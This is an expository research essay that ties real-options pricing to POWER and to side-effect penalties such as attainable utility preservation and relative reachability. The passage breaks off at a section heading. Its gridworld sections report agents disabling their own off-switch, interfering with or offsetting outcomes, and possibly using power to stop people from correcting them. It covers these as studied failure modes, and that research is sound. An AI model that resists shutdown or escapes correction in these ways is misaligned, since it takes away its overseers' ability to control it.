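The number of options an agent has doesn't depend on how much their rewards vary, but POWER and the price of a financial option do.

### Why volatility raises an option's value

In Pindyck's example, the price of a widget moves from $100 to either $150 or $50. Suppose it instead moves to either $200 or $0, again with equal chances. The average price is still $100, so building the factory today still gains $300 on average. But a firm that waits a year has an even chance of getting a factory worth $2,200 for $800. Its average gain is $700 a year from now, or $636 in today's money, up from $386 in the original example. The firm gains more if the price rises, and if the price falls it doesn't build, so it still loses nothing.

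Volatility makes an option more valuable only if it might change what the holder does, so a small amount may add nothing. If the price moves only to $125 or $75, the factory will be worth at least $825, so a firm that waits will build in either case. Waiting is then worth $273, the same as if the price were certain to stay at $100.

### The same result for power

For any one plan f, the agent's average reward f·R is linear in the rewards R. An agent that knows its goal picks the plan with the highest average reward, so its attainable value is a maximum of linear functions. Such a maximum is convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two goals is at most the average of its values at the two goals. This holds because the midpoint's best plan, if used for both goals, earns on average what it earns at the midpoint, and an agent that knows which goal it has can do at least as well.

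Now spread the rewards out by adding random noise ε that averages zero whatever the original rewards were. For any original reward function R,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_f f\cdot(R+\varepsilon)\,\middle|\,R\right]\ \ge\ \max_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[f\cdot(R+\varepsilon)\,\middle|\,R\right]=\max_f f\cdot R.$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. It holds because an agent that knows the noise before choosing a plan can ignore it. Averaging over R shows that the spread cannot lower POWER. The committed value doesn't change because it depends only on average rewards, so any increase in POWER is an increase in the flexibility premium. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* uses the same inequality to show that learning cannot make waiting worse.

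We can try this at the junction, where each room's reward was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, by replacing a reward of x with one that is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The new reward averages x, so this is a spread of the right kind. Each room's reward is now equally likely to be 0 or 1. Room A still averages 1/2. The best reward available from the hall is 1 unless both of its rooms have a reward of 0, so the hall's POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

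The hall's flexibility premium has grown from 1/6 to 1/4, although the doors and the average rewards have not changed. A penalty proportional to the premium would grow by half because the evaluator chose a different distribution, unless whoever set the penalty's scaling term allowed for this.

As with the widget factory, more spread sometimes has no effect. If only room B's reward becomes a coin toss, the hall's POWER is already 3/4. The agent enters B when B's reward is 1 and enters C when B's reward is 0, so making C's reward more extreme wouldn't change its choice.

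### How the rewards vary together

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them:

$$\max\{B,C\}=\frac{B+C}{2}+\frac{|B-C|}{2}.$$

If rooms B and C have the same average reward, the hall's premium is half the average gap between their rewards. This gap depends on how much each reward varies and on whether the two vary together.

If B and C always share the same reward, like the hundred identical rooms described earlier, the gap is always zero and the hall's POWER is 1/2. At the other extreme, B might be a hot room and C a cold one, so any goal that gives B a reward of x gives C 1 − x. With uniform rewards, the better room's reward is then between 1/2 and 1, and the hall's POWER is 3/4.

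| Each room's reward | B and C always agree | B and C are independent | B and C are opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0 or 1 on a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In every case, the average reward in each room is 1/2, but the hall's POWER ranges from 1/2, the same as a single room's, to 1, the highest possible value.

The table is consistent with the convexity result, whose proof requires the added noise to average zero whatever the original rewards were. Replacing independent uniform rewards with coin tosses that always agree makes each room's reward vary more, yet POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.50. This change doesn't meet the proof's condition. If the original rewards were 0.9 and 0.1, the new rewards would have to average 0.9 and 0.1, but two rewards that always agree can't have different averages.

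Partial correlation matters too. If both rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between them, the hall's premium is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the premium to 32 percent of what it would be with independent rewards. Correlation can also matter more than the number of rooms. If rewards follow a bell curve, three rooms offer a smaller premium than two rooms with independent rewards when the correlation between each pair of the three is above 5/9.

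Traders have a close equivalent to the hall, called a "rainbow option" (MathWorks). One type gives its holder the right to buy whichever of two assets is worth more. The hall is an option of this type with an exercise price of zero. *Options on the minimum or the maximum of two risky assets* (Stulz, 1982) gives formulas for pricing such options. A rainbow option usually costs less than two separate options because the holder gets only one of the assets. Likewise, the rewards of B and C add up to 1 on average, but the right to choose one of them is worth only 2/3 when the rewards are independent and uniform.

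A trader pricing a rainbow option on two shares can estimate their correlation from past prices. An evaluator has no comparable record of the goals an agent might have had. Turner and colleagues note that independent uniform rewards are the maximum-entropy distribution, which roughly means that using them requires the fewest assumptions about rewards between 0 and 1. That is a sensible default for an evaluator who knows nothing about the rooms. But if the evaluator knows how two rooms are related, treating their rewards as independent overstates the agent's power when the rooms are nearly the same and understates it when they suit opposite goals.

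### Risk that the agent can't act on

The spread so far has been across goals, but risk in the world can have a different effect. Suppose an agent's goal gives room B a reward of 0.9, and we replace that reward with a coin toss that, after the agent enters, permanently sets it at either 1.8 or 0. The agent can't leave, so entering B is still worth 0.9 on average. Attainable value already averages over what the world might do, so risk that the agent discovers too late to act on adds nothing to it.

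Risk does add value when the agent learns the outcome before it chooses. Suppose every goal values the two rooms in the same way, and each room is worth 1 or 0, depending on its own coin toss. If the agent finds out only after entering, the hall is worth 1/2. If a light above each door shows whether that room is worth 1, the hall is worth 3/4, because the agent can enter a lit room whenever there is one. As with the stuck door to room B, this gain is part of the committed value, since the rule "enter a room with its light on" is best for every goal.

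A wider spread means that the possible goals differ more strongly about the rooms, not necessarily that the evaluator knows less. Suppose an evaluator starts with independent uniform rewards and then learns exactly what the agent would get in room B. The hall's POWER may go up or down, but on average it stays at 2/3. Part of the premium becomes committed value, because the evaluator can now name a better fixed plan, which is to enter B if its reward is above 1/2 and C otherwise. The premium therefore falls from 1/6 to an average of 1/24.

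### How volatility affects the decision to wait

Volatility also affects how long someone should keep an option before using it. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs.

McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper gives the example of a government that could build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building would damage the park permanently, while a decision to wait can be reversed at any time. Let V be the value today of the canal's future benefits, F its fixed cost, including the harm to the park, and r the interest rate. V grows at an average rate α and fluctuates randomly, with a variance of σ² a year. If the chance to build never expires and investors are indifferent to risk, the government should build once V reaches the threshold V*, where

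$$\frac{V^*}{F}=\frac{b}{b-1},\qquad \tfrac12\sigma^2\,b(b-1)+\alpha b=r,$$

and b is the positive solution of the second equation.

If the benefits have no trend and their variance equals the interest rate, b is 2 and the government should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The variance equals the interest rate when, for example, interest is 2 percent and the benefits have a standard deviation of about 14 percent a year. At 20 percent, the working paper's figure for stock market volatility, the threshold rises to 2.6 times the cost. With the 14 percent standard deviation, the right to build a canal whose benefits only just equal its cost is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost, although the canal's net present value is zero.

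Other changes shorten the wait. Raising the interest rate from 2 to 5 percent lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.56. A 3 percent annual chance that the benefits will vanish permanently has the same effect, because there is less to gain by holding an option that might disappear.

An agent in the hall has no reason to wait in this way because its rewards are fixed, but a principal whose needs keep changing might have one.

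The threshold also depends on the investment being irreversible. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, considered a firm that can always recover the full cost of its equipment. Uncertainty has no effect on when such a firm should invest. If a machine costs $1,000, interest is 5 percent and wear is 10 percent a year, the firm should run the machine whenever it earns at least $150 a year, and sell it otherwise. They found that even slight irreversibility makes the problem much closer to the fully irreversible case than to the fully reversible one.

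All these comparisons hold the project's current value fixed while its volatility changes, much as the proof for POWER holds average rewards fixed. In practice, the project's value may change too. McDonald and Siegel point out that if a project does well when the stock market does, risk-averse investors may demand a higher return as the project becomes more volatile, which can lower the value of the option. Berg, Mölls and Willershausen, in *(Real-)Options, Uncertainty and Comparative Statics*, also find that more uncertainty need not raise an option's value if the underlying asset's value can change as well.

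### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the valuer knows the probabilities. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; journal version 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki asked what happens when a firm has only a range of plausible probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, and use "risk" only when the probabilities are known.

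Their example is a firm with a patent, which can build a factory now or wait to see whether the next period brings a boom or a slump. Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 30 in the first period if the firm builds it now. In the second period it earns 180 in a boom and 60 in a slump. If boom and slump are equally likely and we ignore interest, building now gains 50 on average. Waiting gains 40 on average, since the firm will build only in a boom.

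| | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of 180 or 60, equal chances | 50 | 40 | Build now |
| More risk: earnings of 210 or 30, equal chances | 50 | 55 | Wait |
| Ambiguity: earnings of 180 or 60, chance of a boom between 20 and 80 percent | 14 | 16 | Wait |

The last row assumes, as Nishimura and Ozaki do, that the firm judges each choice by the worst probability in the range, which here is a 20 percent chance of a boom. Both risk and ambiguity make waiting the better choice, but risk raises the patent's value from 50 to 55, while ambiguity lowers it to 16. Waiting is better under ambiguity only because its value falls by less than the value of building immediately, since a firm that waits never builds in a slump.

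In their continuous-time version, ambiguity acts like a cut in the expected growth rate, and the cut is larger when profits are more volatile. Higher volatility therefore lowers the value of a factory that is already running, which would not happen if the firm knew the probabilities.

This result depends on judging by the worst case, which differs between evaluators. Suppose an evaluator is confident that rewards are uniform but knows nothing about how B and C are correlated. The hall's POWER could then be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. A cautious company that wants to keep its own choices open should use 1/2, which makes the hall no better than room A. A regulator worried about the agent's power should use 3/4. The ambiguity therefore lowers the value of flexibility to the company and raises the penalty a cautious regulator would set.

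### How traders price options without knowing the odds

Traders can price many financial options without choosing probabilities for the outcomes. Suppose a share costs $70 and will soon be worth either $80 or $60, and an option gives its holder the right to buy the share for $70. The option will pay either $10 or nothing. A trader who borrows $30 interest-free and buys half a share for $35 will get the same result, since the half share will be worth $40 or $30 and the trader has to repay $30. This package costs the trader $5 ($35 minus the borrowed $30), so the option should also cost $5. If it sold for $6, someone could sell the option, buy the package and keep $1 without risk.

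This calculation doesn't use the probability that the share will rise. A buyer who is 90 percent sure of a rise expects the option to pay $9 on average, but can still get the same payoff for $5. Economists call this method *replication*. It works because the share price already reflects what investors believe about the company and how they feel about the risk.

If nobody trades the underlying asset, replication fails. In *The Limitations of No-Arbitrage Arguments for Real Options*, Hubalek and Schachermayer (1999) considered an option on one brand of crude oil when investors can trade only another, similar brand. They proved that unless the two prices are perfectly correlated, the option could have any positive price without giving anyone a riskless profit. Trading in the other brand can't disprove an optimist's very high price or a pessimist's very low one. They call this result economically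 absurd, since nobody would pay ten times the price of the oil for an option on it, and conclude that the price has to depend partly on the valuer's preferences and beliefs.

Trading a close substitute still reduces risk. In their simplified model, the best strategy for trading it leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance in the option's payoff, where ρ is the correlation. That is 19 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and 2 percent at 0.99.

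Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, shows how much can depend on the choice of substitute. In his example, a company can buy and develop a gas field for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to decide in two years. An analyst picks a listed gas producer, Newfield, with twelve times the reserves, and values the field at a twelfth of Newfield's market value, about $157 million. With a volatility of 25 percent, the standard formula values the two-year option at $19 million, so the company should refuse it. The value rises to about $23 million, and the company should accept, if volatility is 30 percent, the top of the range that traders in Newfield's options expected. Borison doubts that a single project would track any particular share closely enough to justify the method.

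Other economists are less worried. Arnold and Shockley argue in *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* that option pricing is justified whenever investors want managers to maximize net present value. Jarrow (2023) shows in *The no-arbitrage pricing of non-traded assets* that an untraded asset can have a unique price if investors demand no extra return for the risk that trading can't remove. These defences are reasonable for gas fields and factories, which earn money and resemble assets that people trade.

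### Valuing options on goals

Some halls would have a market price. Suppose room B contained gold and room C contained oil, and a company could send its agent for whichever was worth more next month. The company would hold the kind of option Stulz priced, and traders could value it from the markets in gold and oil.

But when the uncertainty is about goals, no comparable asset is traded. Nobody sells one that pays out if an AI system's reward function favours room B, or if a principal changes its goals. The valuer therefore has to choose which goals to include, which is itself hard, as well as their probabilities and a discount rate.

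These choices can change which option looks better. With a discount rate of γ = 0.7 and independent uniform rewards, the delay in the hall makes turning right worth 0.47 per step on average, less than the 0.50 from turning left. With independent coin-toss rewards, turning right is worth 0.53. The two evaluators would therefore recommend opposite turns, even though they agree about the layout, the discount rate and the average reward in every room.

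Some comparisons hold whatever distribution the evaluator chooses. Removing a door never increases the POWER of the hall. If every room has the same average reward, the hall never has less POWER than room A, however the rewards vary or move together. Other results, such as the hall's POWER of 2/3, are correct only for a particular distribution, so an evaluator who reports them should also report how widely the rewards vary and how they are correlated. None of these results is an objective price. Traders can profit from a mispriced share option until its price changes, but no such trade exists to correct either of two evaluators who disagree about an agent's possible goals.

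## Penalties on changes in what an agent can attain

A designer can penalize an agent for how much power it holds (a *level penalty*) or for how much an action changes what it can do, compared with some reference point (a *change penalty*). The best-known penalties are change penalties, which researchers developed to deal with side effects, such as the broken vase in the earlier example of an agent carrying a box.

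### The vase and the omelette

Some irreversible effects are part of the job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that could save a little time by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

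$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has reached, $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state, d measures the deviation between the two, and β sets the penalty's weight. Suppose that walking through the vase saves time worth 1, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking the vase or the eggs incurs a penalty of 10. The agent then walks around the vase but breaks the eggs. The designer does not have to list which effects are acceptable, because the agent incurs the penalty only when the task reward outweighs it.

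Besides the penalty's weight, the designer has to choose a baseline and a measure of deviation, and each choice can cause different problems.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. They call this *interference*, because the agent prevents a change that it didn't cause and that its task gives it no reason to prevent.

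The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to take it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an agent that has rescued it keeps being penalized for the difference at every step, unless it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. This fault is called *offsetting*.

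*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both faults with a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent incurs no further penalty and gains nothing by putting it back.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures and compare them: one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The agent is then penalized when it lets go of the vase.

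In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe a case that this remedy doesn't solve. An agent has to open a door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning, although the earlier paper preferred the stepwise version.

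Each recommendation suits its own example. In both, the agent could undo the result of an earlier action. Closing the door would undo a side effect, while putting the vase back on the belt would undo the task. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases, because the difference depends on what the designer wanted.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

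### Measuring the deviation

One natural measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

$$\mathcal R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The *unreachability* penalty is

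$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t)=1-\mathcal R(s_t;s'_t).$$

An agent that breaks one vase can never return to a baseline in which the vase is whole, so it receives the maximum penalty of 1. Breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. Similarly, an agent that has to break an egg could set the kitchen on fire without increasing its penalty.

*Relative reachability* looks at every state, not only the baseline. It is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each one:

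$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\max\{0,\ \mathcal R(s'_t;z)-\mathcal R(s_t;z)\}.$$

Here n is the number of states, and z stands for each of them in turn. This penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, nothing else in it can change, and there is no discounting. With every vase intact, the agent can reach any combination of whole and broken vases. Breaking one rules out half of these combinations, so the penalty is 1/2. The penalty is 3/4 for breaking two, 0.999 for ten, and almost exactly 1 for all 100. Breaking the first vase adds about as much to the penalty as breaking the other 99, so an agent that has already broken ten has little reason to spare the rest.

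*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the one the designer really has in mind. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the attainable value for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

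$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

If attainable utility preservation (AUP) has one auxiliary goal for each vase, with a reward for every step on which that vase is whole, then the penalty for breaking 100 vases is 100 times the penalty for breaking one. Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP that has one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it, and penalizes only losses in attainable reward.

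The AUP penalty differs from the change in POWER, even if the auxiliary goals come from the same distribution. Suppose an agent in the hall could permanently replace room B with a new room D, and every room's reward is independent and uniform. The hall's POWER would stay at 2/3. But for a typical goal, the reward in the better of C and D differs from the reward in the better of B and C, by 1/6 on average. AUP would therefore penalize the swap, while a penalty on changes in POWER would be zero. Krakovna and colleagues object to penalizing losses of empowerment for the same reason. An agent that replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase might destroy the vase without losing any empowerment.

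AUP also covers more than flexibility. It would charge for an action that raised every room's reward equally, which leaves the flexibility premium unchanged.

### The scaling term

The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total value the agent could attain after doing nothing for one step:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

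Doubling every auxiliary reward now makes no difference, because it doubles both the penalty and the total that the penalty is divided by. Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward still matters, because it raises the total without affecting the penalty. The designer can remove that effect by dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead.

When finishing the task ends the episode, the scaling term makes the penalty for finishing equal to the penalty weight λ. In the paper's experiments, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The agent can earn no auxiliary reward after that, so every $Q_i$ for the finishing move is zero. The penalty before scaling therefore equals the scaling term, and their ratio is 1. Finishing is worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. At any weight above 1, the agent would lose by finishing, so it never does.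 This threshold equals the task's reward, so a task worth 50 would have a threshold of 50.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. The agent could permanently push a crate into a corner, bump into a person walking back and forth, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. In the off-switch grid, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, so it can't reach its goal without disabling it. The best outcome in that grid is for the agent to shut down with the task unfinished.

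The auxiliary goals contained no information about crates, people or vases. Each assigned every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, like the uniform goal distribution in the earlier examples of POWER. The default was 30 goals, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that protects a few random goals will often protect the right one.

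They also changed one part of the method at a time. In the table, "pass" means that the agent achieved the best result.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
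| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, without simulating later steps | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The off-switch column matters most for a penalty on power. If the agent does nothing, it is shut down and can't attain anything, so every auxiliary value falls to zero. Disabling the switch keeps those values positive, which is a gain relative to doing nothing. A penalty that counts only losses ignores this gain, so the agent disables the switch and goes on to its goal. AUP penalizes gains too, so the agent incurs a very large penalty for disabling the switch.

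Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran a version of this test with the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both losses and gains left it alone. They point out that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making useful improvements.

Simulating later steps matters because $Q_i$ assumes that the agent will act optimally for goal i from the next step on. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch one step later, so $Q_i$ is nearly the same whether it disables the switch now or does nothing. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of at most 1, while a comparison with actually being shut down gives 250 at the paper's discount rate of 0.996.

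Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains. Their results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for replacing states with random goals. Krakovna and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. With a stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Unreachability failed in the box world under every baseline. The agent couldn't restore the starting state whichever way it pushed the box, so it took the shortest route and left the box stuck in a corner.

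### A larger world

Assigning a random reward to every state is practical only when there are few states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a much larger test environment, concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way.

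Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made AUP work there with a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent's task was to create or remove cells of certain colours. Its task reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those cells.

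| Task | Side effects, relative to an agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, a penalty can raise the reward on the task itself. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster. An agent that already acted optimally couldn't benefit in this way, since a penalty could only distract it from its task.

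A simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, protected green cells better than AUP did in two of the tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. The AUP agent stopped moving when its penalty weight was high.

The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but the AUP agent still caused fewer than the unpenalized agent, even when every episode used a new level. Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary goal is enough because destroying patterns lowers the value an agent can attain for most goals. If that is right, a single auxiliary goal could still miss damage that affects only a few unrelated goals.

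### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 future-tasks method gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete a second task that nobody has specified yet. On its own, this bonus causes interference, since a future task might involve the sushi. Suppose the world will move permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it, and the future task is to reach one of the two. The agent can keep both states within reach by preventing the change. At a discount rate of 0.99, Krakovna and colleagues' condition implies that the agent has an incentive to prevent the change unless the future task is at least 100 times as likely to be reaching the second state as reaching the first.

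Their solution is a filter. An imaginary second agent starts from the inaction baseline and attempts the same future task, and the real agent earns the bonus only once both have succeeded. In a world without chance, the bonus for task i is proportional to

$$\min\{V_i(s),\,V_i(s')\},$$

where s is the agent's state and s′ is the baseline. The agent gets the full amount if it can do the task at least as well as it could have done by default, and nothing extra for doing better.

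The method did well in small worlds. When the researchers calculated the bonus exactly, the agent left the sushi alone, went around a vase, and avoided getting boxes stuck while it collected coins. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state didn't protect the boxes, because the agent had to do something irreversible and lost that bonus whatever else it did. The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the bonus caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without a bonus.

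In a world without chance, the filtered bonus gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so it should have the same weakness at the off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the imaginary agent can't complete any future task, so the minimum is zero whether or not the real agent disables the switch.

### Should gains in power cost anything?

Option theory gives no obvious reason to charge for gains. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that doesn't know its principal's goal but will learn it later. It is like an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for many possible customers. If the agent has the same chance of learning the goal at every step, it can act optimally by maximizing

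$$\bar R(s)-w\ \mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s')-V_R^*(s)\right].$$

Here $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward over the possible goals, s′ is the state that some baseline policy would have reached, and w is a positive weight that rises with the chance of learning the goal at each step. (When the baseline policy involves chance, the formula averages over the states it might reach.)

This method resembles AUP, but it keeps the sign of the difference in attainable value. The agent loses reward when its attainable value falls below the baseline and earns extra reward when it rises above. This incentive is correct for an agent that will loyally adopt whatever goal it receives, because greater ability lets it serve the principal better.

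The derivation assumes that the principal can always deliver the new goal. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might use its power to stop them from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach it. Penalizing gains in what the agent can attain guards against these possibilities. But this penalty doesn't follow from the value of keeping options open, and it makes the agent give up some improvements that a loyal agent should make.

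Another approach is to protect the off-switch separately. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for a human's decision, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, limiting side effects with an AUP-style penalty, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that an agent that maximizes a suitably weighted sum of these objectives in a one-round game will always wait for the human. The agent then relies less on AUP, because its willingness to accept correction no longer depends on the choice of auxiliary goals.

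These methods remain hard to apply to today's systems. In their review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found early results promising but important problems unsolved. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's comparison with a cautious baseline but replace attainable values with evaluators' scores and adjust the penalty's weight as violations occur. Researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents during evaluation, not training, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

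### Whose options the penalty protects

AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent can attain. The designer cares about what the principal can attain and uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in. This works for the vase because breaking it takes the same options away from the agent and the principal.

The AUP penalty works less well for things that the agent and its principal can't both use at once. Suppose there is one key to room B, on a table that both can reach. If a very patient agent pockets the key, its own attainable values hardly change, because it could have picked up the key at any time, so its penalty is close to zero. But the principal can now enter only room C, and with independent uniform rewards, the principal's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the agent dropped the key down a drain instead, it would lose access to room B too, and would be penalized.

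*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding other agents' expected rewards to the agent's own. In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that opened with a single shared key. The second agent followed a fixed routine, while the first learned behavior that depended on how much weight its reward gave to the second's reward.

| Weight on the second agent's reward | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
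|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and the second agent gains 90, so even a small weight is enough to make the first agent return it. A weight above 1 only changes who has to wait, and the total reward stays the same.

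The basic method encourages the agent to help others as well as to avoid harming them. One variant gives no credit for improving on the starting state, and another tries to keep other agents' skills usable, which is closer to protecting their options. (Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power also looks at what people can do, but counts the goals they can achieve.)

Unlike AUP, all of these variants require the agent to have some idea of what others want or can do, and the designer to decide how to compare one agent's rewards with another's. In another example, the agent gives one neighbour's garden so much weight that it builds a fence around it, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic information about other agents' values.

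An agent can sometimes estimate another's situation from its own experience. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, combined an AUP-like penalty with a bonus based on how the agent would value being in the other's place. Their grid contained vats that the agent could smash, some with a person trapped inside. In one layout, an agent with only the penalty rescued the person 0.3 percent of the time, because smashing the vat was irreversible. With the bonus added, it rescued the person 99.8 percent of the time, and in a similar layout without a person, it left the vat intact 99.2 percent of the time. The method relies on the agent and the person being alike. The agent could also get stuck in a vat, so it had learned that being in one was bad.

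In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) contrasts his method with AUP and the future-tasks method, which use an extra reward to protect the agent's own options. Balogh instead vetoes actions based on harm to the person affected. In his simulated world, people ask an agent for water, which is sometimes poisoned, and the agent has two steps to respond. If the water is poisoned, continuing with its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves the agent too little time to fetch clean water. The veto therefore blocks both continuing the task and handing over the poisoned water, so the agent has to replace the water.

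A large enough task reward can outweigh a fixed penalty but not a veto. In one of Balogh's tests, agents with the veto never poisoned anyone, even when the reward for their own task rose to 60, compared with 3 for bringing someone clean water. One of the five agents still neglected requests it could have met, because that version of the veto considered only immediate harm. With a version that also considered later harm, agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

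The veto requires an accurate model of each action's consequences and a list of what counts as harm. The list is short in a world with thirsty people and poisoned water, but Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues designed their penalties for worlds where nobody could write the whole list in advance.

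## What irreversibility and learning imply for a penalty on power

AUP has no formula for setting its penalty weight λ. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent does its job, and they loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how badly specified the reward might be. Economics offers a more definite way to set λ, at least for an agent that ignores the possibility of waiting.

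### How large the charge should be

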